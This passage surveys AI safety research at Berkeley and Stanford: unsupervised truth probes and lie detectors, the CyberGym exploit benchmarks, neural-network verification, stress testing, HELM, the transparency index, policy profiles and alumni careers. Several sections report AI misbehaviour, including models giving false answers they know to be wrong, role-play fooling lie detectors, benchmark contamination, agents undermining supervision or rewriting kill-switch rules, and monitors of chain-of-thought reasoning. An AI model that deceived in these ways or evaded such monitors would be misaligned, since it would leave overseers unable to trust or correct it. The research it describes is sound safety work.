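A language model may give a false answer even when its network contains the information needed for a true one. For instance, a model rewarded for answers that people like may learn to repeat a popular mistake. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues, including Steinhardt, looked for a way to recover the true answer from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They wanted a method that didn't require known correct answers, because people may not know the right answers to the questions they ask future systems.

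The method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

1. Take many yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the trace of the word itself.
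4. Fit a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true.

The probe has no answer key, so the researchers fit it by using the fact that exactly one of the two versions must be true. If p₁ is the probability for "Yes" and p₂ the probability for "No", the fitting program tries to minimize

[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

The first part penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the penalty is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. In the first case, the probe's final probability for "Yes" is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85.

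Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the sets. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward "Yes" or "No". A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%.

The researchers then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This didn't mislead most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was the best evidence that the method could find the truth when the model's answers were false, though it came from a single model.

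A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the probe could be finding something else. They proved that a probe can get a perfect score by sorting the questions into any two groups, such as those with an even number of letters and those with an odd number. A probe that gives "Yes" a probability of 1 for the even questions and 0 for the odd ones, and "No" the reverse, is completely consistent and has a penalty of zero, but its probabilities don't depend on which answer is correct.

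The proof shows only that such probes exist, and training might still produce probes that track the truth. So the team added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews and asked whether each review was positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them perfectly identified the added word instead. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict it. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the method finds whatever feature stands out most.

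Research on such probes has continued, with mixed results:

- In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), one lie-detecting probe scored 0.109 when it read a model's 20th layer and 0.936 at the 40th, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even at the 40th layer, it did no better than chance with a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms. Another detector reached 91% accuracy under the same conditions.
- *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tried eight earlier probes on models playing characters who say false things, and found that role-play could mislead them.
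- *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained to recognize true statements did not consistently pick out a model's actual lies in a game.

Steinhardt's group has moved on to extracting more information from activations. In LatentQA, which ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists for a 2026 conference, Pan, Lijie Chen and Steinhardt train language models to describe activations in ordinary language, so a person could ask about much more than whether a statement is true. The descriptions can be wrong, so the researchers still need a way to check them. Steinhardt also runs Transluce, a nonprofit lab he co-founded to build tools for understanding AI systems.

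### Testing agents on real security flaws

Song's group measures how well AI agents can reproduce known security flaws, a skill that can help both defenders and attackers. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 widely used software projects. An agent gets a project's code and a short description of a flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The agent succeeds if the input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one, so scoring is automatic and doesn't rely on another model's opinion.

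OpenAI's GPT-5 got the best score in the paper, 22.0%, with extended reasoning. Without it, GPT-5 scored 7.7%. In further tests, the agents found 34 flaws that nobody had reported, and the researchers told the software's maintainers. Anthropic and the Chinese developers of Kimi and GLM have used CyberGym in published documents about their models' abilities.

By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 83.1%, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the 22.0%, because Anthropic used all the tasks and the earlier score came from a sample of 300, but the different task sets are unlikely to explain a nearly fourfold rise. The security company depthfirst now recommends harder tests because the gap between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning for the benchmark more than real ability (*Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*).

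*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a harder test from the same Berkeley group, tests whether an agent can find a flaw without being given a description, demonstrate it and repair it. The repair must remove the flaw without breaking the project's own tests. The benchmark has 920 flaws from 139 projects. AI agents did much of the benchmark's setup, and a human expert rejected 26% of the candidates that reached the final check.

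Agents could usually repair a flaw but had trouble finding and demonstrating one. One reason may be that the median project has 613,227 lines of code, and the median repair changes seven. Defenders can therefore often use an agent to fix a flaw that somebody has already found, but they can't count on it to find the flaw before an attacker does.

The group also worked on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit 898 flaws that developers have since repaired. Researchers from three other institutions took part, and staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic contributed. Berkeley RDI, a campus center that Song co-directs, runs a competition in which teams build and test agents and benchmarks. More than 1,300 teams had joined by February 2026, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026).

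### Checking systems against written rules

Seshia's field is formal methods, in which engineers write down exactly what a system must do and use mathematics to check that it does. Chip designers have done this for decades. Checking a car controlled by a neural network is much harder, because nobody can write an exact description of the network's behavior or of everything the car might meet on the road. Seshia calls his approach Verified AI. His group describes traffic situations in a programming language called Scenic, writes the safety rules as formulas, and runs many simulations to estimate how often the car follows them.

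Those estimates can take a lot of computing. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026), which began as a Berkeley class project, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues reduce the computing needed by dividing a route into reusable pieces. They simulate a straight road, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout separately, then combine the results to predict what would happen on a longer route.

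Simulations of separate stretches can't simply be combined, because a car may leave the straight road at 40 miles per hour while most of the intersection simulations start at 20. The method therefore gives more weight to the intersection runs that start the way the previous stretch ended. If no runs start that way, the estimate can be badly off. In the worst of 28 test cases, the new method estimated a 43% chance of meeting a requirement, while simulating the whole route gave 31%.

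Given 15 minutes each, the new method produced on average 14.6 times as many simulated drives as the old one, and its estimates were off by 0.029, compared with 0.039 for the old method. Each error is measured against the same method's estimate from a separate experiment with 1,000 simulated drives per whole route or piece, so it reflects the method's consistency rather than its accuracy. When the researchers gave both methods the same total computing time, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.038 and 0.039. The new method saves computing time because it can reuse the same simulated pieces for all seven routes in the study, while the old method has to start again for each one.

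*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) defines and ranks formulas for 19 driving rules, such as avoiding pedestrians and staying in the lane. The penalty for breaking a rule is 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In an example with four rules, the penalties are 8, 4, 1 and 1. The penalty of 8 is for a collision and exceeds the other three combined, so the car should swerve out of its lane to avoid one.

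A simple rule can have more than one reasonable formula. For keeping a safe distance from other cars, Chang and colleagues could penalize either the closest approach or the total intrusion on that distance over the whole drive. The first formula favors a car that is always slightly too close over one that has a single near miss, while the second can favor the car with the near miss. The team found that its rules agreed well with people's judgments of real drives.

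### Standards and policy

Berkeley's governance researchers also write rules, but for companies. The AI Security Initiative at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity is best known for *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). A profile adapts a general standard to a particular use. This one builds on the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and on the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. Developers of large models who follow it identify likely uses and misuses, set limits on the risks they will accept, test their models against those limits, and decide at each major stage whether to go ahead. Its eight authors include Dan Hendrycks of CAIS and Brandie Nonnecke, then director of the CITRIS Policy Lab, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*.

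The *Risk-Management Standards Profile* is voluntary. Its Berkeley authors consider that a weakness of the current system, and have called for mandatory standards and for regulators with enough power and money to enforce them (Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*). The main published use of the profile is an accompanying retrospective test that applies its guidance to existing models. The test is evidence that the guidance is usable, but a developer delaying a release because of the guidance would be better evidence of its influence.

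In February 2026 the initiative published a second profile, for AI agents that act with little supervision. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) names six authors, including Nada Madkour and Jessica Newman. The profile covers risks such as agents copying themselves, working together against their users or undermining supervision. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) accepts that these risks are real but argues that the proposed controls assume the condition they are meant to secure. An off switch is little use against an agent that can change the rules for using it. Carey raised a similar problem for CHAI's off-switch theory.

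The AI Security Initiative and the CITRIS Policy Lab also set up the AI Policy Hub, which supports Berkeley graduate students from different departments while they do research for policymakers. Newman also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is meant for many governments.

The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, led by Andrew Reddie, studies AI as part of its work on war and weapons. The charity Founders Pledge gave $1.86 million to start it. Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* describes the lab's subject as existential threats from new military technologies. AI is a large part of that subject. In 2026 the lab's podcast discussed a Google deal with the Pentagon, Claude Mythos and a year of cyberattacks reported by Anthropic (Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's *BRSL Weekly Brief*).

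### How this work differs from CHAI's

CHAI's best-known results are theorems about idealized machines. They don't go out of date, because the off-switch result holds for any machine that meets its assumptions, however capable it is. But today's chatbots don't meet those assumptions. CyberGym tests real models that people can use, but the benchmark went from very hard to nearly solved in about a year, and its scores don't show how future models will perform.

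The two approaches can also complement each other. Pan and colleagues showed that a more capable agent can suddenly start doing harm under a reward that looked reasonable, which is a reason to take CHAI's theory seriously. They had no reliable way to prevent such failures. Assistance games offer one in principle, but a developer can't use the theory to predict how often a given reward will fail or at what network size.

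The clearest disagreement is between CHAI and Seshia's program. Formal verification requires a correct statement of what the system should do, and Russell starts from the premise that people are bad at writing one. Written rules may be good enough for driving, where most people agree on what a crash is. They would be much harder to write for a general assistant that has to weigh a user's health against their privacy.

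In practice, the groups' research overlaps. CHAI researchers have beaten real Go programs and trained an assistant in Minecraft. In 2025, Russell and Steinhardt wrote a paper with Jiahai Feng on reading a language model's representation of a situation from its activations (listed in dblp, *Jacob Steinhardt*). That year, CHAI's Dragan also worked with Steinhardt and Erik Jones on how people can do harm by combining models that are each safe alone.

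## What safety and governance research is done at Stanford?

Most safety research at Stanford is about making AI systems reliable and fair, and holding their makers accountable. Engineers at the Stanford Center for AI Safety look for ways to prove or test that systems such as collision-avoidance software work correctly. Researchers at the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) score language models and the companies that build them. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) trains people in AI policy. Only the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) focuses mainly on catastrophic risks, though the Stanford Center for AI Safety now lists alignment among its topics.

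### Proving what a neural network will do

Engineers can test a neural network by running it on many inputs and checking the outputs, but verifying it means proving that the outputs meet a requirement for every input in some range, including untested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Kochenderfer, who co-directs the center with Barrett, co-wrote the paper.

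ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. They tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict" (no action needed), and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the instruction with the lowest score.

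One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead is flying almost straight at the drone at high speed. The verification program searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in this range for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score and is therefore the network's output. If the program proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

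The difficulty comes from the network's hidden units. Each one adds up weighted values from the previous layer, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It has two cases, and each is linear:

- active: the sum is at least 0, and the output equals the sum;
- inactive: the sum is at most 0, and the output is 0.

Once the program picks a case for every unit, the network becomes linear, and a standard method called the simplex algorithm can determine whether a counterexample exists. For example, a tiny network might have one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and output their sum. Engineers could prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1 by checking all four cases. If only the first unit is active, the output is x, and if only the second is active, the output is −x. Both are at most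 1 in this range. The units can be both active or both inactive only when x is 0, and then the output is 0.

Every extra unit doubles the number of cases. Ten units give 1,024 cases, and the 300 units in each ACAS Xu network give about 2 × 10^90, far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

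Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting. It starts with values that may break the rules, such as a unit's output that doesn't match its input, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also calculates limits on each unit's value and doesn't split a unit if those limits show that it must be active throughout the range. The researchers found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

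Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks the team checked, in just under eight hours in total. Another property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the original table's. Engineers had noticed this fault in simulations and planned to fix it by retraining.

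These proofs cover only the network's advice, not whether aircraft that follow it avoid each other. Katz and colleagues proposed combining their method with a separate analysis of that question. They also used rounded arithmetic for speed, so a rounding error could in principle make a proof wrong.

Stanford researchers later rewrote Reluplex from scratch as a tool called Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the current version. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original method to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. But much of the progress has come from elsewhere. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, none of them from Stanford. The winner, from a team at the University of Illinois, calculates limits for every unit layer by layer on graphics processors and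 splits the problem into cases only where the limits are too loose.

The ACAS Xu networks, with 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) each, are now among the smaller benchmarks in the competition. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the properties to be verified for it are narrow, such as whether changing a few pixels can change the label. The competition also includes transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but its contributors cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible. Kaulen and colleagues still call verification an open problem. They found inputs that broke a requirement on one computer and met it on another because the computers rounded numbers differently.

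### Looking for likely failures

Nobody can yet prove much about a whole encounter between aircraft, which involves two pilots, sensors, and software that engineers can run but not inspect. Kochenderfer and colleagues at NASA, MIT and elsewhere developed adaptive stress testing for such systems. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), a reinforcement learning program controls the chance events in a flight simulator, such as how the pilots steer before they get an alert. The program gets a higher reward when the aircraft come closer together and when the events leading up to that approach are more probable.

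Probability matters because almost any system fails under strange enough conditions. For example, no self-driving car can avoid a driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment. Engineers learn more from failures that could plausibly happen.

The team tested a prototype of ACAS X, the system for ordinary airliners, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. In 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the program found a near collision, with the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an alert, and the pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft. The program also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Some happened because the system told all three to climb at the same rate.

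The researchers started with dangerous encounters and the program searched for bad outcomes, so the 18% doesn't measure how often the system would fail in normal use. In a separate set of nearly 6 million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 0.017%, compared with 0.022% for the system it was to replace. The researchers reported their findings to the ACAS X developers, and a standards body accepted the system in September 2018. But stress testing can't prove that a system is safe. In the 82 encounters where the program found no near collision, the researchers couldn't tell whether one was possible.

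*ASTPrompter* (2024) later applied the method to language models by training one model to write prompts that lead another to produce unsafe text. The training favors prompts with likely wording, since ordinary users rarely type the gibberish that some other attacks use.

The center's annual meeting on October 5, 2026, had the theme "Trust, Verified". Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026* gives the following program, along with student talks, posters and a talk by the medical researcher Tina Hernandez-Boussard with no title yet:

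| Speaker | Affiliation | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mykel Kochenderfer | Stanford | How engineers can know that a system is safe |
| Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant | Cohere, a language-model company | Language-model safety in complex social settings |
| Dave Orr | Anthropic | Classifiers, access control and monitoring for Claude |
| Conrad Stosz | Transluce | Better tests of AI companions |
| Hamed Hassani | University of Pennsylvania | Attacks spread across several agents |
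| Sydney Katz and Robert Moss | Valgo, their startup | Continuous monitoring of safety |
| Houjun Liu | Stanford | Stress testing of language models |

A year earlier, the outside speakers had come mostly from companies working on physical machines. Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Annual Meeting 2025* lists talks by Waymo, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the self-driving truck company Torc. Barrett's own talk that year was about checking code that AI systems write. Language models were much more prominent at the 2026 meeting.

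### Scoring language models

CRFM's researchers measure how models perform in practice rather than trying to prove things about them. In 2022, companies tested their language models on different tasks and in different ways, so buyers and researchers couldn't easily compare them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common test, HELM, and reported results for 30 models from 12 organizations. The average model had been tested on 17.9% of HELM's main tasks before this work and 96.0% after it.

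HELM has 16 main tasks, such as answering questions about a story or summarizing a news article. The researchers give every model the same prompt, usually with five solved examples, and score what it writes on up to seven measures:

- Accuracy: how often the answers are right.
- Calibration: whether the model's confidence is justified. Answers it rates 70% likely should be right about 70% of the time.
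- Robustness: how accurate the model stays when the text contains typos and similar changes.
- Fairness: how accurate it stays when, for instance, the dialect changes.
- Bias and toxicity: whether it writes stereotyped or abusive text.
- Efficiency: how much time and computing it needs.

The team could measure 98 of the 112 combinations of sixteen tasks and seven measures. Keeping the measures separate revealed weaknesses that don't show up in an accuracy score. A model built by Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 72.6% on questions about stories, but only 38.9% after the researchers made small changes to the text. Every model with the necessary data did worse for some groups of people than for others. For example, Meta's OPT was much worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in white English.

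HELM's scores depend on the prompts used. Liang and colleagues note that changing the prompt can move the same model's accuracy on the same task from 30% to 80%. Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison consistent but may favor some models over others. The team also knew little about which models had been trained on the test questions. *HELM Lite*, a shorter version, is also vulnerable to such training because its questions are public. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained "cheating" models on the test questions for all ten HELM Lite tasks.

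A bug in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) removed the passages that some questions were about, and correcting it in 2026 slightly changed some scores. CRFM has since stopped developing HELM. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software since June 1, 2026, and will add no new results to the leaderboards, so the leaderboards won't show how the newest models compare.

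### Scoring the companies

CRFM also leads the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they reveal. The team defines 100 yes-or-no indicators and gives a company one point for each it satisfies. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them, and 36 concern how people use the model and how it affects them. The team contacts companies, collects and scores information, and lets the companies respond before publication.

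*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares three editions of the index. Wan is at Berkeley, and the other authors are at Stanford, Princeton and MIT.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team's search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
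| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by 7 companies, the team's search for 6 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points from 2024, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

It is hard to say how much of the overall drop reflects greater secrecy. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them stricter, as Stanford University (2025) noted when it announced the results. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% of those contacted in 2025. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies score considerably higher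 when they write their own reports and work with the team, so a low score may partly mean that a company didn't take part.

Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. No company in the 2025 edition adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, the information HELM's researchers lacked.

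A more basic objection is that the Index measures disclosure, not conduct. A company earns a point for publishing the risk thresholds at which it would act, however high it sets them. All indicators also count equally, so disclosing water use earns as much credit as disclosing which outsiders tested a model before release. Investors and regulators therefore can't use the total score to identify the safest company. The results for individual indicators are more useful, because they show what information a government could get only by requiring companies to disclose it.

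The team also has ties to the industry it grades. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, joined Google in October 2025, after the scores were final. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford independently reviewed his work.

### Policy and catastrophic risk

HAI, the university-wide institute, connects this sort of measurement to lawmaking. Graduate students work about ten hours a week in its AI Policy Working Group under Bommasani, the law professor Daniel Ho and the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo. Stanford HAI's *AI Policy Working Group* describes possible projects on how governments evaluate AI tools, how AI capabilities relate to economic effects, and how to price training data. The group lists the Transparency Index as past work, along with papers on governing open models and on reporting harm from AI much as doctors report the side effects of drugs.

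HAI's most widely read publication is probably the AI Index, an annual report that collects data on research, model performance, investment, laws and public opinion. A related tool ranks countries by their strength in AI. The AI Index gives policymakers a common set of figures, and safety is one of many subjects it covers. It is separate from the Transparency Index, which grades individual companies.

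The mentoring program MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, began under SERI. SERI's April 2026 symposium, on the theme "Emerging Technologies and Existential Risk", focused on governance and technological solutions. Russell opened it with a half-hour talk on the theme. According to CISAC, later sessions covered weapons of mass destruction, energy and the environment, defense against biological threats, and what the public thinks of such risks.

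Two of the eight sessions, taking up 90 of the 315 minutes, had AI in the title. In one, Colin Kahl of Stanford and Barry Pavel of the research organization RAND discussed AI and geopolitics. In the other, Rob Reich and Florence G'sell, both of Stanford, discussed AI's large-scale effects on society. None of the session titles mentions a technical method for keeping control of advanced AI, so attendees interested in that topic had to rely on Russell, who was visiting from Berkeley.

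### Which groups work on loss of control?

The Stanford Center for AI Safety has broadened its aims. When it had four professors, it wanted to develop rigorous techniques for trustworthy AI to help society adopt it. Its current mission is to make AI "safe, trustworthy, and beneficial for humanity", and the five research areas in its 2026 overview include alignment and human oversight. But its best-known methods come from aviation, where the usual danger is that a machine fails at its task rather than that it competently pursues the wrong goal.

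| Group or project | Its own aim | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | Safe, trustworthy and beneficial AI | Reliability, with some work on alignment and oversight |
| HELM | More transparent language models | Performance, reliability and fairness |
| Transparency Index | More openness from AI companies | Accountability |
| HAI's policy group | Connecting AI research with public policy | Accountability and effects on society |
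| SERI | Safeguarding the future from global risks | Catastrophe, including from AI |

Verification would be valuable for controlling advanced AI if engineers could apply it. One obstacle is the size of the models. The other, which Seshia's program at Berkeley also faces, is that nobody has a formula that identifies every reply in which a language model is trying to escape supervision.

Stress testing is easier to transfer, because engineers only need to recognize a failure and estimate how likely the events leading to it are. Liu's talk at the 2026 meeting was about using stress testing to make language models "less deceptive", which is closer to the problem of control than anything else in the program. But researchers would need a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving them, and the lie detectors that followed the work of Steinhardt's group at Berkeley don't yet provide one.

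## Where do doctoral students and postdocs go afterwards?

In September 2026 the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley listed 22 alumni on its website, including 15 former doctoral students. Five of these former students worked at safety nonprofits, four at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, three as professors at other universities and three in other industry jobs. Students from other Berkeley groups have taken similar paths, and several people from Stanford came to safety work through Berkeley.

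### CHAI's former students

| Job, according to CHAI | Former doctoral students |
|---|---|
| Safety nonprofit (5) | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (CAIS), Daniel Filan (MATS), Lawrence Chan (METR) |
| Google DeepMind or OpenAI (4) | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI) |
| Professor elsewhere (3) | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton) |
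| Other industry (3) | Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

Gleave co-founded FAR AI, a research nonprofit where Gates heads community work. Filan manages research at MATS, the mentoring program that began under SERI.

A job at a frontier lab isn't always a safety job. Shah works on DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. CHAI's *Sam Toyer* lists Toyer on OpenAI's model safety team. Watkins is a "member of technical staff" at OpenAI, a title that doesn't specify her subject. Dennis has worked on building training environments automatically, so that agents learn faster and cope better with unfamiliar situations. This could make agents more dependable, or simply more capable. At least seven of the 15 therefore work for a safety organization or a lab's safety team.

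Some of the professors also do safety research. Fernández Fisac, for example, co-wrote the 2026 paper about the robot that helps a person build shapes out of blocks.

Three of the other seven alumni were postdocs or research fellows. Karthika Mohan became an assistant professor at Oregon State, Erdem Bıyık became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California, and Alex Turner joined DeepMind's scalable alignment team. The remaining four are two research engineers, a director of partnerships and a former undergraduate.

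The list is out of date in places. Hadfield-Menell's entry says he "will be starting" at MIT in July 2021, and Chan's describes him as both a former and a current doctoral student. General Motors stopped funding robotaxi work at Cruise, Kurutach's employer, in December 2024. CHAI also has no section for former interns, although some later became doctoral students or safety researchers.

The alumni section also omits several graduates. Of the four new PhDs Russell named in 2023, it lists only Gleave and Dennis. Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, is absent, and Paria Rashidinejad, who took a postdoc at BAIR, is listed as a current research fellow. Erik Jenner and Scott Emmons, two of Russell's former students who now work at DeepMind, are also missing. Emmons earlier co-founded FAR AI, according to Foresight Institute's *Scott Emmons*.

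Adding these four people brings the total to 19 former doctoral students: six at DeepMind or OpenAI, five at safety nonprofits, four professors, three in other industry jobs and one postdoc. Jenner and Emmons both work on safety, which raises the number known to do so at a frontier lab from two to four. CHAI's own list therefore understates how many of its students the labs' safety teams have hired.

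CHAI can take only limited credit for some of the people on the list, since at least five of the 15 (Sadigh, Hadfield-Menell, Fernández Fisac, Shah and Gilbert) started their doctorates before the center opened in 2016. The first three of these are the only professors among the 15, and all had finished by 2020. Those of the 15 who left later now work at companies or nonprofits, although some, such as Gates and Gilbert, took university postdocs first. This could reflect the growth of safety jobs outside universities, but the numbers are small and Bajcsy, a 2023 graduate, is a counterexample.

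### From Berkeley to the labs

Collin Burns has worked at Berkeley, OpenAI and Anthropic on much the same problem, which is that people may not be able to supply reliable answers for training models. He first helped Hendrycks, Song and Steinhardt build two widely used tests of language models, one covering many academic subjects and the other mathematics. As a Berkeley doctoral student, he then led work with Steinhardt on finding true answers in a model's activations without being given the correct answers. At OpenAI, he was first author of a paper, listed on his homepage, on using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. dblp's *Collin Burns* also lists a 2025 paper, written with Anthropic researchers, on drawing out a model's abilities without human labels.

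In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Burns to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models for the government. The department soon gave the job to Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (2026) reports that the department changed its mind while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight* instead describes him as the center's previous director and reports that the administration forced him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. His homepage doesn't name a current employer.

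Erik Jones earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science at Stanford, then went to Berkeley for a doctorate with Steinhardt, according to Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jones*. By April 2025 he was a researcher at Anthropic (Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025)).

Jones also continued his line of research after he moved. At Berkeley, he worked with Dragan and Steinhardt on how someone could do harm by combining models that are each safe alone. The dblp page *Erik Jones* lists a 2026 paper, with a different set of co-authors, on recovering harmful abilities by training a model on the outputs of a safeguarded one. In both cases, a developer who tests only its own model could miss the danger.

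Micah Carroll earned a statistics degree at Berkeley in 2019 and worked at CHAI as a research intern before becoming a doctoral student of Dragan and Russell (Wonderfest's *Micah Carroll*). He has studied whether recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed, change what their users want. He is now on leave from the doctorate and works on OpenAI's safety team (MATS's *Micah Carroll*).

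Carroll's homepage still describes him as a fifth-year student, so personal pages go out of date as well. A count of completed doctorates would also miss him, because he went to OpenAI before finishing his. His recent work appears in OpenAI's publications. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote with 11 others, presents data for testing how well a monitor can catch misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

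At CHAI, Erik Jenner tested monitors meant to detect misbehavior from a model's internal activations. He joined DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team in February 2025 and contributed to a paper on monitoring chains of thought, according to MATS's page *Erik Jenner*.

### Between Stanford and Berkeley

Some researchers have moved between the two campuses. Sadigh finished a Berkeley doctorate in 2017 and became a Stanford professor. Her student Bıyık earned a Stanford doctorate in 2022, then went to Berkeley as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan before leaving for Southern California. Sadigh and Bıyık both study how robots can learn from and work with people, as does Dragan's lab.

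Ben Plaut, another Stanford PhD, joined CHAI as a postdoc to study how models handle unfamiliar inputs. He thinks many safety failures happen because a model generalizes incorrectly from what it has learned. Gates moved the other way, from a Berkeley doctorate in cognitive science to a postdoc at Stanford's HAI and CISAC. Gates planned to do an ethnography of AI researchers there, a close study of how they work and think, and later joined FAR AI.

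Ganguli, who made the clearest move from Stanford to a frontier lab, was a member of staff. He took a first degree at Berkeley and a doctorate in neuroscience at New York University, then became the first research director of Stanford's HAI. He later started the societal impacts team at Anthropic, which he leads. None of the people named here went straight from a Stanford doctorate to a frontier lab's safety team. Others may well have done so, because Stanford has many AI doctoral students outside the groups that use the word "safety".

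### Moving back to a university

People also leave companies for universities. Steinhardt did his graduate work at Stanford (Hertz Foundation, *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*) and worked at OpenAI before becoming a Berkeley professor. Fernández Fisac was a research scientist at the self-driving car company Waymo between his Berkeley doctorate and his post at Princeton. Abbeel, already a Berkeley professor, spent 2016–2017 as a research scientist at OpenAI and then returned to Berkeley.

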